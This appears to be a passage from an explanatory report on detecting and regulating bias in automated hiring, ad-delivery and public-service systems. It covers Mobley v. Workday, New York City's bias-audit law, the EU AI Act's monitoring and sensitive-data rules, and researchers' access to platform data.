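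In advertising, the correction can also affect the comparison group. A corrected housing ad that wins more auctions to be shown to women may take those ad slots from uncorrected housing ads. The uncorrected ads will then reach fewer women than they otherwise would, making the correction seem more effective than it is. Correcting all the ads in some cities and none in others would largely avoid this, but it requires many cities because they differ from one another.

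The test should also use a measure that the system wasn't designed to improve. The VRS adjusts bids to reduce variance in impressions, so a fall in variance shows that the software works as intended. The number of people reached is a more independent measure, and enquiries or signed leases would be better still, although many things besides the ad affect those. For a tool like Smart Check, the test should cover both the groups that the developers balanced and those they didn't.

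Finally, the results should include the numbers for each group, not just the gap. In a trial of a housing ad, $1,000 might reach 300 men and 220 women in uncorrected cities, and 250 men and 240 women in corrected ones. The gap shrinks from 80 people to 10, but mostly because the ad reaches 50 fewer men, while it reaches only 20 more women. A regulator might accept this for a single flat but reject it for a programme with room for everyone. For a fraud check, where being selected is a burden, the results should show whether the number of people wrongly investigated fell in each group.

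## Who can see the records, and what does the law require?

Finding a bias or testing a correction often requires records from more than one organisation. In hiring, the software vendor has the model, the employer has the records of decisions, and a rejected applicant may have only an email.

| | Usually has | Can establish alone | Can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Model, training data, test results | How a score changes when one detail of an application changes | Whom employers hired, or how those people performed |
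| Employer or agency | Decisions, overrides, some outcomes | Selection rates for each job | Why the software ranked people as it did |
| Affected person | Their own qualifications and one result | That they were refused, and how quickly | How others fared, or whether software was involved |

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. The software recommends 50 from group X and 40 from group Y, and the employer hires 10 and 5 of those it recommended. An employer that kept only its final decisions would find an impact ratio of 0.5, but couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the software and how much from its managers. The vendor's log shows a ratio of 0.8 for the software. The managers hired 20% of the people recommended from X and 12.5% of those from Y, a ratio of 0.625. The ratios multiply (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), so the managers contributed more to the gap than the software.

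Barcelona's employment agency couldn't have done this calculation reliably, because it didn't systematically collect employers' final decisions. Galdón-Clavell also found that nobody kept a record of candidates left out of a search.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use, shows how hard it can be to bring such records together. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some rejections came within hours, which suggests automation, but a simple rule about a required licence could work just as fast, and their speed doesn't show how the software treated other people.

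Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let Mobley argue that its tools have a disparate impact, meaning they disproportionately harm certain groups, whatever the intention. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. According to HR Dive, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026.

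On June 22, 2026, the judge allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its technology looks only at job qualifications. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

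The fight over evidence has gone less well for the applicants.

| Records | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Workday's bias tests, with their data and code | Workday can withhold them as confidential legal advice |
| Data on applicants to Workday's customers | Workday doesn't have to produce them, because it has no legal right to demand them from customers |
| Workday's reports to federal agencies about its own workforce | Workday must produce them |
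| List of customers using the HiredScore AI features | Workday must produce it |

The first three decisions come from an order of May 29, 2026, summarised in Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Lin upheld the order on June 24. The fourth decision dates from July 2025, according to Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025).

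The workforce reports are a poor substitute for the other records. The standard federal form counts employees by job category, race and sex, so it leaves out age and rejected applicants. The customers' applicant data would be far more useful, but the employers that the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to ask Workday.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* required them to supply their own lists of the employers they had applied to through Workday, but they had no way of knowing which of those employers had switched on the AI features. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday now argues that there is no evidence its tools scored most of them. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. Both points may be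 correct, but they mostly reflect missing records and are weak evidence that the tools are fair.

Workday's one argument about outcomes is that the applicants, in their statements, describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But people who join such a case have mostly been rejected everywhere, so they would describe the same outcomes from both groups even if the features had made rejection more likely.

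Complete records from the same employers could support a much better comparison. Suppose that, after some employers enable a feature, the share of applicants over 40 who get an interview falls from 10% to 7%, while the share for younger applicants stays at 12%. If neither share changes at the other employers, the feature is a likely cause. The analyst would need the applicants' ages, though graduation dates on CVs might be good enough.

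Lin will hear arguments on March 9, 2027 about whether the applicants can continue as a group. If they can't, each person would have to pursue these records separately.

### The federal retreat

Federal agencies once supported cases like this one. The EEOC filed a brief in Mobley's case that cited its guidance on AI and adverse impact. The agency later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding.

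The order mainly argues that disparate-impact liability treats an unequal result as near-proof of discrimination, so employers protect themselves by considering race when they hire. The administration regards that as discrimination in itself. The Office of Legal Counsel extended this objection in its 2026 opinion against the hiring guidelines.

Critics reply that Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991, so a president can't repeal it. They add that a gap alone doesn't decide a case. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary, and the applicant can answer by showing that a less harmful alternative would work as well. Software also has no intentions, so a law that banned only deliberate discrimination would probably not cover a tool like the health score that predicted spending, whose designers apparently meant no harm.

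The two sides disagree partly about how employers react to the threat of a lawsuit. The test does what its supporters want if most employers look for better predictors of job performance, but the administration's objection has merit if most adjust their numbers until the impact ratio passes 0.8. Selection rates can't show which reaction is more common, because both would narrow the gap between groups.

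Private lawsuits can continue, but individuals lack a federal agency's power to investigate. They have to obtain records through the courts, which in Mobley's case has taken years.

### New York City's bias audits

Some cities and states require employers to create or keep evidence before anyone sues. Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers can't use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that a tool is being used.

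The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a disparity among the top candidates. Suppose 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y apply, and 50 from each group score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are from group X and 4 from group Y, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

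The audits don't have to cover age or disability, two of the main issues in Mobley's case. They can also combine data from several employers, and combining data hid most of the disparities in the pymetrics records. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found only 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has decided that its tool is exempt, or doesn't use such a tool.

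Galdón-Clavell also cites the study's finding that 96% of published audits reported passing ratios. The share of all hiring tools that would pass could be lower, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply and not publish the audit.

The city relies heavily on complaints, but applicants rarely know enough to make one. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the city had found one problem. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they are unlikely to deter employers if the city seldom finds violations.

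Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This gives a rejected applicant time to find a lawyer, who can then request the data. The regulations also make an employer's bias testing, or its failure to test, relevant in a discrimination case. According to Mills, Connecticut employers have been unable since October 1, 2026 to defend against a discrimination claim by blaming AI.

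### Monitoring under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is broader. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, usually the companies that develop them, to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. According to He and colleagues, providers must check for discrimination, but the Act doesn't specify how.

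Much of the data has to come from deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough to compare selection rates, but checking COMPAS's predictions required two years of follow-up, and loan defaults can take longer to appear.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for most standalone high-risk systems, but a few days before that date the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now start on December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write technical standards for complying with the Act. It also lets hiring tools operate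 for another 16 months without this monitoring duty.

A company that meets an Article 72 standard may still breach discrimination law. As He and colleagues point out, EU courts ask whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and whether it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. A fairness measure can help answer only the first question.

### Privacy against measurement

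Checking for discrimination by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law generally prohibits companies from processing. The main exception is when a person gives free and explicit consent, but regulators doubt that job applicants can consent freely to an employer's request.

The original AI Act made a narrow exception that let companies use sensitive data to look for bias while developing a high-risk system, but He and colleagues found no clear permission to do the same once the system was in use. A developer could therefore check its training data for ethnic bias but have no straightforward way to find out whether the finished system rejected more people from one ethnic group.

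The 2026 amendments added Article 4a, which widens the exception. Providers of high-risk systems can use sensitive data when doing so is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, deployers and companies with other kinds of AI system can also do this if it is strictly necessary to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

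The permission includes deployers, most of whom don't train models, which suggests that it covers live decisions. But for providers, the wording published by artificialintelligenceact.eu still refers to the Act's rules on training and test data, so a cautious company may want a court or regulator to confirm that live decisions are covered.

Permission also doesn't guarantee that a company will get the data, because applicants can refuse to answer. The platform that worked with He and colleagues worried that asking would make candidates trust it less. That concern is reasonable, because a list of applicants' religions or sexual orientations can leak, or a later owner of the company can use it for something else. But a company that never collects the data may discriminate for years without anyone being able to prove it.

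Computing results without revealing each person's answer reduces this conflict, but other safeguards can make it worse. The original exception required companies to delete sensitive data after correcting a bias and prohibited them from passing it to others. These rules protect applicants, but an outside auditor can't repeat a calculation once the company has deleted the data.

### Researchers' access to platforms

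Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, gives researchers two ways to get data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

EU law gives researchers two kinds of access to platform data. The first covers public information, such as posts and their share counts. The second covers internal records, which could include what a feed showed to each user. To get these records, researchers apply to a national regulator. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and study a systemic risk in the EU, which can include discrimination. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if the platform doesn't have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

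Researchers' access to public data under the EU's Digital Services Act has worked poorly. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok imposed burdensome procedures on researchers, often leaving them with incomplete or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. Researchers have been able to apply for internal records only since October 29, 2025, more than a year and a half after the Act took full effect.

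Researchers could use internal records to answer questions that automated accounts can't, such as whether real women and men with similar viewing habits see different job advertisements. The records would still be observational, unless the platform had run an experiment and researchers could get its results. Article 40 doesn't cover most hiring software, lenders or welfare agencies, where a biased decision may do more harm than a biased feed.

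### The risk of finding a disparity

An employer that tests its hiring tool may find a problem that a rejected applicant can later use in court, while an employer that never tests has no such results to hand over. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, by the law firm Houston Harbaugh, presents Workday's success in withholding its bias tests as a model for others. To limit this risk, it recommends that lawyers choose the data and design the comparisons, and that companies keep these tests separate from any they run for regulators. It also warns companies not to cite good results in court unless they are prepared to reveal the data.

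The argument for this secrecy is that companies would test less if every result could become evidence against them. A confidential test may still lead a company to fix its software, which helps applicants who never hear about it. But outsiders can't tell whether a company fixed the problems it found. Workday says publicly that it tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, and the court decided that mentioning the tests outside the case didn't oblige the company to disclose them.

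US credit law lets a lender keep some voluntary self-tests confidential, but only if it takes appropriate action when a test shows that it has probably broken the law. The protection covers new evidence, such as reports from people who pose as borrowers, but not a statistical analysis of the lender's existing loan files. Most of the methods for checking decision records would therefore get no protection.

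Outside access lets people examine a system without relying on the company's own account. The state auditors in New York found problems that the city had missed at the same companies, and independent researchers found disparities in the pymetrics data that the company's combined analysis had not shown. Galdón-Clavell cites research arguing that sending test cases to the model isn't enough, and that auditors also need to know how an organisation developed and uses the system. The kind of access also matters, since Meta's outside reviewer could check the company's arithmetic but not the totals it supplied.

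Operators object to outside access to their records for several reasons. Competitors could learn from a model or a list of clients, applicants never agreed to let strangers read their files, and an outsider may mistake chance for bias. The last objection is serious for a platform with thousands of vacancies, because many of them will show a gap by chance. The platform that worked with He and colleagues wanted guidance on how many candidates a comparison needs before anyone should act on it.

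Most of these are reasons to control access rather than refuse it. When Workday objected to revealing its full client list, Lin accepted that disclosure could harm the company and had it give a list of employers to an administrator instead, according to HR Dive. Researchers can work with files that contain no names and correct for the number of comparisons they make.

The fear of lawsuits is harder to accommodate, because any rule that keeps a true finding out of court also keeps it from the people the system harmed. This fear also affects which systems outsiders can study. The vendor pymetrics opened its records voluntarily, but a vendor that expected worse results could have refused, so voluntary studies may make hiring software look fairer than it is.
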